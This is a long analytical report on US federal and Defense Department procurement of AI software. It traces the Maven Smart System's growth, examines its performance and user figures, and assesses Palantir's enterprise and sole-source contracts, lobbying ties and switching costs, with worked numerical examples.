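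AI companies have made similar offers through OneGov, a programme that the General Services Administration (GSA) started in April 2025 to negotiate purchases for the whole government. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots for $1 per agency for a year, and Google charged less. At these prices, an agency can try all three products on the same work before committing to one, but its staff can also spend a year getting used to a product before anyone knows its full price. The duty to research the market before seeking bids applies only above a set contract value, so an agency that accepts a $1 offer may never have to make the comparison that Palantir went to court to obtain.

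Agencies sometimes acquire AI as part of a product they are buying for another reason. GSA bought software to track the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and the supplier included a customer-service chatbot that GSA had not asked for. GAO sees one advantage in this, which is that agencies get new features sooner. But an agency that did not request an AI feature is unlikely to have contract terms covering it, which raises the risk of unexpected costs or of a model that becomes less reliable over time. GAO examined only 13 purchases in depth, and its sample cannot show how common such extras are.

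### Speed and its costs

The best argument for fast entry is the record of slow procurement. The Army spent billions of dollars on DCGS-A over more than a decade, and soldiers testing it in 2012 still lost their work several times a week. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that a standard contract can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer new. A short trial also limits the damage from a bad choice. A GSA official compared today's AI market to the early days of search engines, when an agency could easily have committed to AltaVista just before Google overtook it.

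Buying quickly can also leave an agency without the right to check what it has bought. The Federal Emergency Management Agency wanted AI to help communities plan for natural disasters, and used an existing contract because a new one would have missed its deadlines. Officials then found that this contract didn't let them require the supplier to test the software after the award.

A trial also protects the buyer only if someone defines failure in advance. The Army used an OTA for Microsoft's augmented-reality headsets. Toh and Ayoub report that the project had cost around $1.5 billion by 2023, when a congressman revealed that most soldiers who tried the headset had suffered at least one physical impairment. A year earlier, the Pentagon's inspector general had found that officials never set basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable wearing it. In the contest between Palantir and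 Raytheon, the Army had set measures in advance, down to the hours of training, and had a second supplier ready if the first failed.

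## How Maven grew from a drone-video project into a standard military system

In 2017, while the government was still appealing its court loss to Palantir, the Pentagon started Project Maven to solve a narrow problem. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of the footage went unreviewed. Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* that analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days searching video for small anomalies. Maven's engineers wanted AI models to search the footage first and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared.

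Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against its part in military AI. Palantir joined soon afterwards and became the main supplier, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Defense Daily reported that Maven was at that stage a set of algorithms for drone video, which commands in Africa and the Middle East were starting to use.

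According to Stanley, even a very good detection model was of little use to an analyst who had to switch between eight disconnected screens and copy the results into PowerPoint. The Maven team sent engineers to work beside analysts and built software to support the whole job, from the first detection to the commander's decision. That software became the Maven Smart System (MSS). "Maven" is still the name of the wider programme, which also produces the detection models.

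In 2022 the Biden administration divided the work between two agencies. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, took charge of the detection models. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for MSS licences and managed the functions that work with text. The handover was slow. That October, Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* that Congress was holding it up.

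### From detection to choice of weapon

Suppose an analyst at Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, is looking for mobile missile launchers. A detection model scans live drone video, finds a vehicle that resembles a launcher and draws a yellow box around it. The analyst can compare the detection with radar and intercepted signals on the same map, then confirm or reject it.

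If the analyst confirms it, MSS can show which aircraft or other weapons could strike the launcher. CSIS describes public demonstrations in which the user compares the options by distance, time to strike and fuel. An algorithm can also propose and rank the options. The user then picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on video.

The ranking depends on a rule, as the count of ready tanks did. Suppose one aircraft could strike in 5 minutes but would have only 10 minutes of spare fuel, and another could strike in 12 minutes with 45 to spare. Ranking by speed puts the first aircraft on top, but requiring 20 minutes of spare fuel removes it from the list.

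Language models also let analysts ask the system questions in ordinary English, search uploaded documents or look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude first supplied these functions, though the department has since moved to replace it. Another tool helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies, which is normally a slow legal process.

The demonstrations show what the software can do, but commands may use it more cautiously. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, a former senior defence official distinguished a system that finds targets for people to review from one that commanders use to run the attack. The official described the second as something that could still happen and called it "a big deal".

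### What the performance figures measure

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used MSS in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises it held in 2023 and 2024. CSIS quotes an assessment that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using MSS matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), mentions a joint project between CSET and the Corps. The assessment probably came from that project, in which case the Corps helped to produce the evidence about its own performance.

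The two numbers may cover different groups, since the 20 are the people in the cell and the 2,000 are the staff who supported the earlier one. The newer cell also had outside help, including from the NGA staff who build detection models and the engineers who maintain the software. The baseline is some twenty years old, so better sensors and communications could explain part of the gain, and the comparison lacks a similar cell that did the same exercise without MSS. An exercise can also only imitate the conditions a wartime cell has to work under.

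The second claim comes from the 2026 war with Iran, which the US military called Operation Epic Fury. CSIS writes that the United States used MSS to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. CSIS does not name the earlier operation it used for comparison. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and munitions are within range and how many targets planners chose before the war.

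The later figures suggest that advance planning mattered. Stanley said in September that MSS had helped to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The first day's total was about three times that average, as one would expect if planners had a long list ready.

Stanley also testified that MSS and a companion data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronise targeting across Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. These are presumably different steps, but he did not define either one or explain how they were timed. His office runs MSS, and he was asking Congress to invest in it.

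A large gain in speed is still believable, because people used to move detections from one system to another by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Those percentages are his rough estimate, but removing that manual step would save time even if the AI contributed nothing.

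Stanley said that AI can often search large datasets more accurately than an analyst alone, and CSIS writes that MSS can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but neither gives an error rate for the detections, a count of mistaken strikes or a figure for civilians harmed. A one per cent error rate would mean one wrong target a day at 100 targets a day, and ten at 1,000. A system that works ten times as fast therefore needs a tenth of the error rate to keep the daily number of mistakes the same.

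### Contracts and users

In May 2024 the Defense Department gave Palantir a five-year contract for the Maven Smart System (MSS), with a ceiling of $480 million. Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System* reports that the contract moved the system from prototype to production, and that the first order, for $153 million, paid to expand access beyond the existing hundreds of licences. The goal was thousands of users in five combatant commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024).

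A year later the department raised the contract ceiling by $795 million, to $1.275 billion through 2029. An Army official said in DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* that the increase was for anticipated future demand and that "no acquisition decisions have been made". According to Toh and Ayoub's figures, the department had obligated less than a quarter of the new ceiling by March 2026.

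The Marine Corps signed for its own Maven licence on 15 August 2025, within five months of a request from the field, according to U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025). U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025) traces the purchase to two urgent requests, one from I Marine Expeditionary Force, a large field command in California. The titles of the requests refer to an AI-enabled platform for battle management and do not name Palantir. Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026) reports that since 1 October 2026 the Corps has told units at every level to give authorised staff their own accounts.

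Officials have given these figures for the number of users:

| Date | Users | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | More than 20,000 | Director of the NGA |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 | James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, speaking in September |
| May 2026 | More than 50,000 | Stanley's testimony |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 | Mazol |

Harper (2026) reports Mazol's figures in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Mazol linked the increase to the war with Iran and said that commands ask for the system as soon as they see what it can do.

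CSIS's estimate of roughly 80,000 users is an extrapolation rather than a count. CSIS took the 20,000 users reported in May 2025 and applied Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months, which gives 80,000 a year later. At that rate, there would be about 50,000 users in January 2026, which matches Mazol's figure, and about 127,000 in September, when he said "over 100,000". The estimate is therefore reasonable.

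The official figures are not precise either. The NGA's director was counting active Maven users across more than 35 software tools, a count that may include people who never open MSS. Stanley testified that the number of users had increased four-fold but gave no starting date. A four-fold increase from Mazol's 50,000 in January would have meant 200,000 users by May.

### How wider use deepens dependence

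Each new user makes MSS more valuable to existing users, because they can all work from the same map. This also makes it harder for any one headquarters to leave, since its staff would lose the shared map or need a second system that exchanges data with the first. Palantir has sold a version to NATO, and the Coast Guard included MSS in its modernisation plan in November 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). A replacement would have to work with all of these organisations.

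Switching to a new platform would also mean reconnecting the data feeds. Central Command's version of MSS drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. If each connection took an engineer two weeks, all 179 would take one engineer about seven years, or a team of twenty about four months. The Defense Department could afford that. It would be harder to get security approval for each connection on classified networks and to keep both systems running during the work, possibly through a war.

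The Army is building the Maven Smart System (MSS) into its courses (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*). In February 2026, it held a week of lessons for future instructors. It expects MSS to automate tasks that soldiers used to do in an older program, the Command Post Computing Environment. Once a few classes of officers have learned only MSS, going back to the older program would mean retraining them.

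The Marine Corps has gone further and made the platform compulsory for one routine task. U.S. Marine Corps (2026) announced that all operational reporting would move on 7 July to ODIN, an application inside MSS. Units used to write situation reports as documents, which each higher headquarters merged by hand. The change should save much clerical work, and it also means a Marine unit cannot file its required reports without MSS.

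Some features of the arrangement limit this dependence. The Marine Corps describes MSS as a government-owned, contractor-operated commercial platform that contains the department's own data and interfaces. Owning the data would make it easier to move to another platform, although it is unclear from this description how much of Palantir's licensed software the government could keep. The department also pays for a way for other companies to build applications on MSS, but those applications depend on the platform too.

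### The March 2026 memo

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make MSS a program of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the military was already using it in every combatant command. Feinberg wrote that the new status would bring stable funding. It would also put MSS in the department's five-year spending plan.

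He also gave the CDAO 30 days to take over running MSS from the NGA, and asked for a study of which office should run it permanently. One option is an office for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the department's long-running effort to connect sensors, weapons and commanders across the armed services.

Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at CSET, told DefenseScoop that there was a bureaucratic case for the decision. The armed services tend not to organise training and maintenance for a system until it becomes a program of record, and MSS lacked formal training. But she thinks Maven grew so fast because it had very little structure, and she worries that the new status could stifle innovation. Stanley's testimony partly supports that worry. He promoted MSS's transition to a program of record, but in the same statement he blamed older programs of record for delivering products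 that were obsolete on arrival.

The former senior defence official supported Feinberg's proposals but saw a risk in how the department might carry them out. If Palantir made MSS the platform beneath all other command software, the official said, "that would lock them in for a decade". Lock-in depends more on whether the department keeps other command systems in use than on the label.

The department has not publicly confirmed that it met the September deadline. In August an official said that it was still evaluating "programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). By November the CDAO had been renamed the Super Intelligence Office, and its website listed only its two most senior leaders. An anonymous source said that Colonel Molly Solsbury, announced as programme director in August, no longer held the post. The Pentagon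 would not say who did, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

The label "program of record" is ambiguous. Palantir said in 2024 that Maven had become a program of record at the NGA in 2023. When DefenseScoop asked how the 2026 transition differed, the Pentagon declined to answer, citing operational security.

### The fiscal 2027 request

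News reports give several overlapping figures for what the Pentagon wants to spend on MSS, so adding them together would count some of the money twice.

| Requested for fiscal 2027 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| More than $2 billion | Mission Command Applications, the budget programme that pays for MSS and related command software |
| More than $1.5 billion | The part of that programme meant to give more people access to MSS |
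| $60 million | Another part, for a browser-based command centre that works with a poor connection |
| $2.3 billion | MSS together with the Joint Fires Network, a separate battle-management system |

The first three figures come from DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). The fourth comes from *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, which lists it as part of $58.5 billion for AI and CJADC2. The Joint Fires Network probably accounts for most of the difference between $2 billion and $2.3 billion.

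Mission Command Applications received a planned $103 million in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in 2026, so the request is more than eight times the previous year's amount. The Pentagon expects to ask for more than $1.9 billion in each of the four years after that. Palantir would not get all of it, because the programme also pays for cloud computing, engineers who connect new data, and other companies' applications.

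It is unclear how much of this money Congress has agreed to provide. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration assumed Congress would fund part of its defence request through a reconciliation bill, which is separate from the annual defence appropriations. Two senior Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee opposed such a bill, and one of them, Mitch McConnell, said it was "safe to conclude" that there would not be one. The published figures for MSS do not show whether any of its funding depended on that bill.

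The $1.5 billion requested for wider access in a single year is more than the $1.275 billion ceiling on Palantir's MSS contract, which is supposed to last until 2029. If the request were fully funded and most of the money went on licences, the department would have to raise the ceiling again or buy them through another agreement.

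## Enterprise agreements and directed spending

On 31 July 2025 the Army signed an enterprise agreement with Palantir that lets offices across the Defense Department order up to $10 billion of the company's commercial products over a period of up to ten years. Feinberg's March 2026 memo also made the Army responsible for future Palantir contracts for Maven, according to LexisNexis' copy of the Reuters report *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core U.S. military system, memo says*. The agreement requires a minimum purchase but does not otherwise oblige any office to choose Palantir. However, it makes buying from Palantir quicker, and possibly cheaper, than buying from a company without such a contract.

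### What the Army agreed to

The agreement merged 75 contracts. Palantir was the main contractor on 15 and a subcontractor on the other 60, supplying its software through another company. U.S. Army (2025) says that ordering directly removes the fees those companies added. If a contractor paid Palantir $10 million for licences and billed the Army $11.5 million, the Army would save up to $1.5 million. It would save less if the contractor had also installed and supported the software, because that work would still need doing.

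The Army also wanted to know what software it was buying. In DefenseScoop's *Army plans big shakeup in software buying practices*, Danielle Moyer, an executive director at Army Contracting Command, said officials can see the brand of a tank's wheels but don't always know whose software a subcontractor has put in a weapon system. The Army could therefore buy the same product twice at different prices.

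Under the agreement, products and services are priced separately, so an office can order 50 licences now rather than buy 100 to allow for growth. Discounts increase with volume. The Army has to spend a minimum amount. Moyer would not disclose the figure, but said in Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal* that the Army can leave "without any repercussions" once it has met the minimum.

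The Army held no competition for the agreement itself. It announced its plan on Friday 23 May 2025 and gave companies until the following Wednesday to respond, with a public holiday in between. GovernmentContracts.us' *Enterprise Agreement (EA) for IT Commercial Solutions* (2025) reproduces the notice. One reason the Army gave was that only Palantir can directly provide its full range of products with the necessary security approvals. Almost any company could make the same claim about its own products, and it doesn't establish whether another company's software could do the job. The Army's better argument, in the same notice, was that Palantir had won the earlier contracts through "rigorous competitive selection".

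The ceiling of $10 billion over ten years averages $1 billion a year, not far above the $903 million in defence revenue that Toh and Ayoub counted for Palantir in fiscal 2025. It therefore looks less high if most of the department buys through this one contract. Federal Compass' *CONSOLIDATED ENTERPRISE AGREEMENT FOR PALANTIR USG INC'S COMMERCIAL SOLUTIONS* puts obligations at $414.1 million and lists orders up to December 2025, the largest for $252.5 million. Toh and Ayoub's figure of $71 million is probably older, since the running total of the listed orders passes that amount in September.

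Four months before the Palantir deal, the Army cancelled plans for a separate $10 billion software competition. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025) suggests the timing was part of a change in strategy. Both $10 billion figures are ceilings, so the match is not evidence that Palantir received the cancelled money.

### How an optional contract becomes the default

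Army officials say the agreement sets out how to buy Palantir's software but leaves open whether to buy it. According to *Smarter Acquisition*, an Army article (Lynch, 2026), an office can place an order once it has chosen the supplier through a competition or obtained approval for a sole-source purchase. Work outside the contracts the Army originally merged is "subject to competition". The Army also promised to reassess the arrangement every 18 to 24 months, so the first review is due between January and July 2027.

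The Army has held at least one such competition. In September 2026 Palantir won a $48.1 million contract for software to track ammunition, after a three-phase contest that took six weeks. Terrill (2026) reports in *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management* that the software will replace nine older systems. By contrast, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Palantir filed a protest because the Defense Intelligence Agency would not consider a commercial product when modernising its data analytics.

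Even so, an existing contract can affect a choice that is formally open. For example, an official might have money for a parts-forecasting tool that must be committed by 30 September. Palantir's terms and prices are already in place. A smaller company may have an equally good product, but the official would first have to negotiate a contract and get the product through security approval. Choosing Palantir could be sensible, but if many officials did the same, the department would end up with a standard platform that nobody had compared with the alternatives.

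Volume discounts can have a stronger effect. Suppose the Army already orders $95 million of software a year from one supplier, which takes 10 per cent off the whole bill once orders pass $100 million. If the supplier charges $10 million for a forecasting tool and a rival charges $8 million, the Army would spend $94.5 million in total with the supplier's tool and $103 million with the rival's.

| | Buy from the supplier | Buy from the rival |
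|---|---|---|
| Orders with the supplier, before discount | $105 million | $95 million |
| Discount | $10.5 million | None |
| Payment to the rival | None | $8 million |
| Army's total bill | $94.5 million | $103 million |

The Army would save $8.5 million by buying the more expensive tool, and the rival could not win on price even by giving its product away. But if the 10 per cent discount applied only to spending above $100 million, the Army would save just $500,000 on its orders with the supplier, and the rival's tool would be $1.5 million cheaper. Moyer described negotiating a discount for the following year once annual spending passed a certain level, but didn't give the level or say which purchases the discount would cover.

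Connections to existing systems also favour the incumbent. In its 2025 notice, the Army cited Palantir's links to "hundreds of Joint and Army systems" as a reason for the agreement. The Army judged bids for the ammunition software partly on the ability to combine data from separate older systems. This criterion is reasonable for such software, and a company that has already connected many Army systems is likely to do well on it.

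The orders cover existing and new uses. In December 2025 the Army placed a one-year, $68.9 million order under the new agreement for its existing Vantage platform, according to HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039-W519TC26F0012*, a record in a commercial database of federal contracts. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the department's networks, used the Army's agreement to order trial licences for its financial operations (HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039-W9128Z25FA010*). An agency that has never used Palantir can thus begin a trial on terms the Army negotiated.

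An order to modernise the screens of the Logistics Modernization Program, an existing Army supply system, looks like a test of the promise to open new work to competition. HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039-W9124P26FA095* labels the order sole-source. The label may carry over from the main agreement, in which case the Army could have compared suppliers before placing the order. Or one of the original 75 contracts may have covered the work.

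### Agreements with other suppliers

Palantir's agreement was the first of a series. Lynch writes that the Army signed 14 enterprise contracts in eight months, replacing 118 separate ones, and could save up to $5.3 billion over the lifetime of the new contracts. She does not explain what the Army compared its prices with. If the estimate measures discounts from list prices, it will rise whenever the Army buys more, even if it buys licences it doesn't need.

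Two other large agreements have similar terms but cover different products.

| | Palantir | Salesforce | Anduril |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | July 2025 | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Ceiling | $10 billion | $5.6 billion | $20 billion |
| Length | Five years, plus an optional five | Five years, plus an optional five | Five years, plus an optional five |
| Main products | Data platforms, AI tools and services | AI, data and cloud software | Lattice, military hardware, computing and support |

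The lengths come from Nextgov's *Army, Anduril enter into new $20B enterprise agreement* (2026) and Washington Technology's *Salesforce signs $5.5B contract with the Army* (2026). Anduril's ceiling is twice Palantir's, but it also covers hardware, so it doesn't mean the Army expects to buy twice as much software. U.S. Army (2026) says the Anduril contract merges more than 120 purchases, offers volume discounts and will not replace competition on future programmes.

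In the same announcement, Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs the task force for defence against small drones, called the Anduril contract "a critical step in establishing a common framework" for making those defences work together. A common framework helps when a radar from one company has to guide a weapon from another. It also means that new radars from any company will probably have to work with Lattice.

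One military service can buy software through another's agreement. Salesforce announced that the Air Force and Space Force had bought a $72 million licence as an order under the Army's contract. This saves them a separate negotiation, and the wider use may lead to better discounts.

When many large suppliers hold enterprise agreements, Palantir has less of an advantage over them, because an office can order from any of them quickly. A young company with one good product and no master contract benefits less. It could sell through a larger supplier's platform, but would then depend on a potential competitor to reach its customers.

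### When the law lets an agency skip competition

Competition is the legal default for defence contracts. Section 3204 of title 10 of the U.S. Code allows exceptions when:

- only one responsible source can supply what the agency needs, and nothing else will do;
- the need is so urgent that delay would seriously injure the government;
- the agency must keep a supplier available for a national emergency, preserve essential research capacity or hire an expert for a dispute;
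- an international agreement, or a foreign government that is paying, determines the supplier;
- another law authorises or requires the purchase from a particular source;
- revealing the need to more companies would compromise national security; or
- the head of the agency decides that skipping competition is in the public interest and notifies Congress.

A contracting officer normally has to justify the exception in writing and certify that the justification is accurate and complete. Poor planning is not a valid reason for an exception.

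Agencies have used more than one of these grounds to buy from Palantir. Urgency was the ground for a $4.5 million pilot licence during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to ProPublica's *PALANTIR PLATFORM PILOT EVALUATION TERM LICENSE COVID-19*. HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039* records that the Army justified the 2025 enterprise agreement on the ground that there was only one source. The Army gave the same reason for an earlier renewal of Vantage, according to the notice reproduced in HigherGov's *Army Vantage, Sole Source, Follow-on, PEO EIS ARDAP*.

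The rule on sole sources lets an agency treat the original supplier of a major system or highly specialised service as the only source for follow-on work if changing supplier would cause unacceptable delays, or would duplicate costs that the agency could not expect to recover through competition. If a rival charged $3 million a year less for five years, but moving to its product cost $40 million, the agency would spend $40 million to save $15 million. High switching costs can therefore become a legal reason not to hold a competition, even if the agency could have kept them lower by making different choices at the start.

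A justification can also define the need by one product's design. When the State Department justified buying Palantir in August 2025, it listed an "ontology-driven architecture" and the ability to write data back to other systems as unique capabilities, according to HigherGov's *Palantir Enterprise BPA* (2025). It might have found other candidates if it had asked only for software that could match records and return an order to the supply system. Palantir itself had earlier sued the Army over a requirement that excluded finished products.

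### The "Funding Palantir" memo

On 4 August 2026 Feinberg issued a one-page memo with the subject line "Funding Palantir". *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Feinberg told the department's acquisition chief and comptroller to fund up to $243.9 million of Palantir services through March 2027, and to work with the armed services on options for paying for more, as needed, until the end of 2028.

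Feinberg wrote that Palantir was helping the department and its main contractors understand delays in producing and maintaining critical munitions and the vehicles that deliver them. A data-integration platform could plausibly do this by matching the parts records of different subcontractors. But Feinberg gave no figures for the improvement, and he didn't say which products he wanted or which budget would pay for them.

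He also cited no legal ground for skipping competition, as *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) points out. This does not make the memo unlawful, because an instruction to find money is not a contract and the contracting officer can write the justification later. Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said in The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir* (2026) that the memo might be read as a request for ideas. He added that the memo's failure to mention the rule suggested that officials either didn't know about it or saw no need to restate it.

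The department could spend the money through the Army's agreement, which is open to other defence agencies and allows single orders of up to $1 billion. The Army says an order would still require a competition or an approved sole-source justification. For a sole-source order, a contracting officer would have to certify that only Palantir could do the work, knowing that the department's second-highest official had already chosen the company.

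An unnamed Pentagon official told Vincent that the memo was "standard practice" and that the department routinely issues similar ones about many companies. The official would not give an example involving another supplier. The Pentagon could support the official's claim by publishing a few of these memos with the commercially sensitive parts removed.

The official linked the memo to Business Operators for National Defense (BOND), a programme that the Pentagon started in February 2026. BOND brings business executives into military procurement to find and remove obstacles to weapons production. People who have run factories may spot problems that career officials miss, but they may also favour suppliers they already know. BOND's deputy director, David Alfonso, reports to George Kollitides, who heads the department's Economic Defense Unit. In October, *The Pentagon awarded $350M to a firm tied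 to a senior DOD official* (Davis and Faturechi, 2026) reported on contracts with a firm tied to Kollitides, including a $281 million consulting deal awarded without competition. The report is about a different company, so it is not evidence that anyone acted improperly over Palantir.

No written justification for the spending existed when The Next Web reported on the memo in mid-August. Sole-source purchases from Palantir have continued elsewhere in government. *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* (Tang, 2026) reports that in October Immigration and Customs Enforcement cancelled a competition for a visa-screening system and moved the system onto Foundry.

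Palantir has received $3.2 billion in federal obligations since 2024, about half of it through contracts awarded without competition, according to figures The Next Web takes from Wakeman. Across the government, awards without competition rose from 12.6 per cent of the total in the first half of 2025 to 14.8 per cent in the first half of 2026. Palantir's share is much higher, but the Army may have raised it by merging its contracts. If Palantir won a contract competitively and the Army then moved the work to its sole-source agreement, new orders for the same software could appear in the records as "not competed".

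### Why the price is hard to check

When a company negotiates a large government contract without competition, it normally has to disclose its cost data and certify that they are accurate, complete and current. If they are not, the government can recover what it overpaid. This requirement comes from a law long known as the Truth in Negotiations Act, which exempts commercial products. HigherGov's record of the Army agreement classes Palantir's software as commercial and also lists the contract as exempt from federal cost accounting standards.

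Army officials can still ask what a manufacturer pays for the same software, but the answer may not help much. Suppose the Army pays $60,000 a year for a licence and a manufacturer pays $40,000. The Army's version costs more to provide because it runs on classified networks, but without cost data an official cannot tell whether this explains all of the $20,000 difference or a tenth of it. Customers also buy different amounts of engineering work and support, which makes prices harder to compare.

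Defenders of the exemption argue that cost rules keep new companies out. Palantir's history supports them, since its lack of a government-standard accounting system was an obstacle in the Army's 2015 competition. A start-up that must rebuild its accounts before its first government sale may decide to sell only to private companies. Cost data are also less informative for software than for tanks, because most of the cost of software is in development and one more licence costs little to supply.

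That argument is weaker for a supplier with $2.31 billion in quarterly revenue. The government could keep the exemption for small first purchases and ask for more information as contracts grow. It could also compare its price with what the supplier charges other customers. Moyer raised the idea of clauses entitling the Army to a discount if a supplier sold the same product for less elsewhere, though she was speaking about enterprise agreements in general. Such a clause could save money without requiring the supplier to disclose its costs, if the Army could find out what other customers paid.

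### Lobbying and personal ties

Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation* (2025), an investigation by a group critical of large technology companies, found that Palantir employed former staff of the White House, the Defense Department, the CIA and Congress. Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman, runs its defence business. Palantir spent more on lobbying in one quarter than Northrop Grumman, a much larger contractor. After the 2024 election it hired Miller Strategies, a lobbying firm with connections to Trump. Palantir did not respond to the group's request for comment.

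People have also moved in the other direction. Trump nominated Jacob Helberg, an adviser to Palantir's chief executive, to a senior economic post at the State Department. Gregory Barbaccia, Palantir's former head of intelligence and investigations, became the federal chief information officer, and Vincent's article links to a report that he will return to the company. Agencies need people who understand the software they buy, and many of those people have worked for the companies that make it. But an official who expects to return to a supplier may find it harder to be strict with it.

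Peter Thiel, who co-founded Palantir, is a longtime mentor to Vice President JD Vance. Trump's 2025 financial disclosure lists a Palantir holding of at least $1 million, and ProPublica's database shows at least 100 administration officials with some investment in the company, according to The Next Web. Federal law bars most officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances, but ethics rules exempt small shareholdings and the law does not cover the president. The number of shareholders is therefore a poor measure of how many conflicts exist, which depends on what each person owned, which decisions they made and whether they had recused themselves.

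Feinberg's disclosures list no Palantir shares, and his former investment firm, Cerberus Capital Management, does not appear to hold any. Senator Elizabeth Warren urged him in July 2026 to recuse himself from matters involving Cerberus, but her letter concerned a missile defence programme. In December 2025, she and Representative Jamie Raskin had asked the inspectors general of the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, which has its own agreement with Palantir, to investigate whether companies were getting no-bid contracts because of their ties to officials. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir, GEO Targeted by Democrats in Call for DoD, DHS Probe* (2025) lists Palantir among the companies they named.

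The timing of the Army agreement is weak evidence of favouritism. A Palantir executive and executives from three other technology companies joined the Army as part of an innovation effort a month before the Army announced the deal. But Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said in Nextgov's *The Army’s giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger* that work on the deal had begun the previous November, while Joe Biden was still president. Garciga also said Hegseth's order on software buying had been a "catalyst" for some suppliers to rethink their contracts with the government.

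## What switching costs are, and the evidence from federal computers and corporate customers

The Army can end its Palantir agreement without penalty once it has spent the agreed minimum, but switching costs can raise the price it pays even if it never leaves. Some of economists' best measurements of this effect come from federal agencies' purchases of mainframe computers in the 1970s and early 1980s.

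### How much extra an incumbent can charge

Suppose an agency's platform contract is about to run out, and a rival offers to do the same work for less. Moving pays off only if the savings over the new contract exceed the switching cost. Money saved in year five is worth less than money saved today, so the agency has to discount it. Let *S* be the switching cost, *b* the rival's annual advantage (its lower price plus the money value of any better quality), *r* the discount rate and *n* the number of years. The agency gains by moving if

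*b* / (1 + *r*) + *b* / (1 + *r*)² + … + *b* / (1 + *r*)ⁿ > *S*.

The left side equals *b* multiplied by a number called the annuity factor:

*A* = [1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ] / *r*.

If the two products are equally good, the incumbent can therefore charge up to *S* / *A* a year more than the rival without giving the agency a reason to leave.

Here is an invented example of what moving might cost a large agency:

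| Cost of moving | Amount |
|---|---|
| Mapping data to the new platform's structure | $30 million |
| Rebuilding applications | $50 million |
| Getting security approval | $15 million |
| Training staff | $10 million |
| Running both platforms during the change | $15 million |
| Total (*S*) | $120 million |

Over five years at 5 per cent, *A* is about 4.33, so the highest premium is about $27.7 million a year. If the rival charged $80 million a year, the incumbent could charge $107 million and staying would still cost the agency less than switching.

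Now suppose the agency had documented its data well and written its applications so that most of the code could run elsewhere. Mapping might then cost $10 million, applications $20 million and parallel running $5 million. *S* would fall by half to $60 million, and the highest premium would fall to $13.9 million a year. The agency could benefit even if it stayed with its supplier, because an incumbent that had been charging the full premium would have to cut its price to keep the contract. How far a real customer can reduce *S* depends partly on which layers of its platform are portable.

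The highest premium also depends on the length of the new contract. Over ten years, the premium on the original $120 million falls to about $15.5 million a year, because the agency can spread the cost of moving over more years of savings. An agency that plans one budget year at a time sees most of the cost of moving but only the first year's savings, so it may stay even when it would gain by leaving.

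*S* / *A* is a ceiling, and a supplier may charge less because it hopes to sell more to the same customer or doesn't know how much moving would cost. It may also use its position in other ways, such as taking longer to fix faults. Product quality also affects how much a customer will pay. If the agency valued the incumbent's software at $10 million a year more than the rival's, it would pay up to $37.7 million a year extra, of which $27.7 million would come from switching costs. An auditor who saw only the two prices could not tell how much of the difference came from switching costs and how much from quality.

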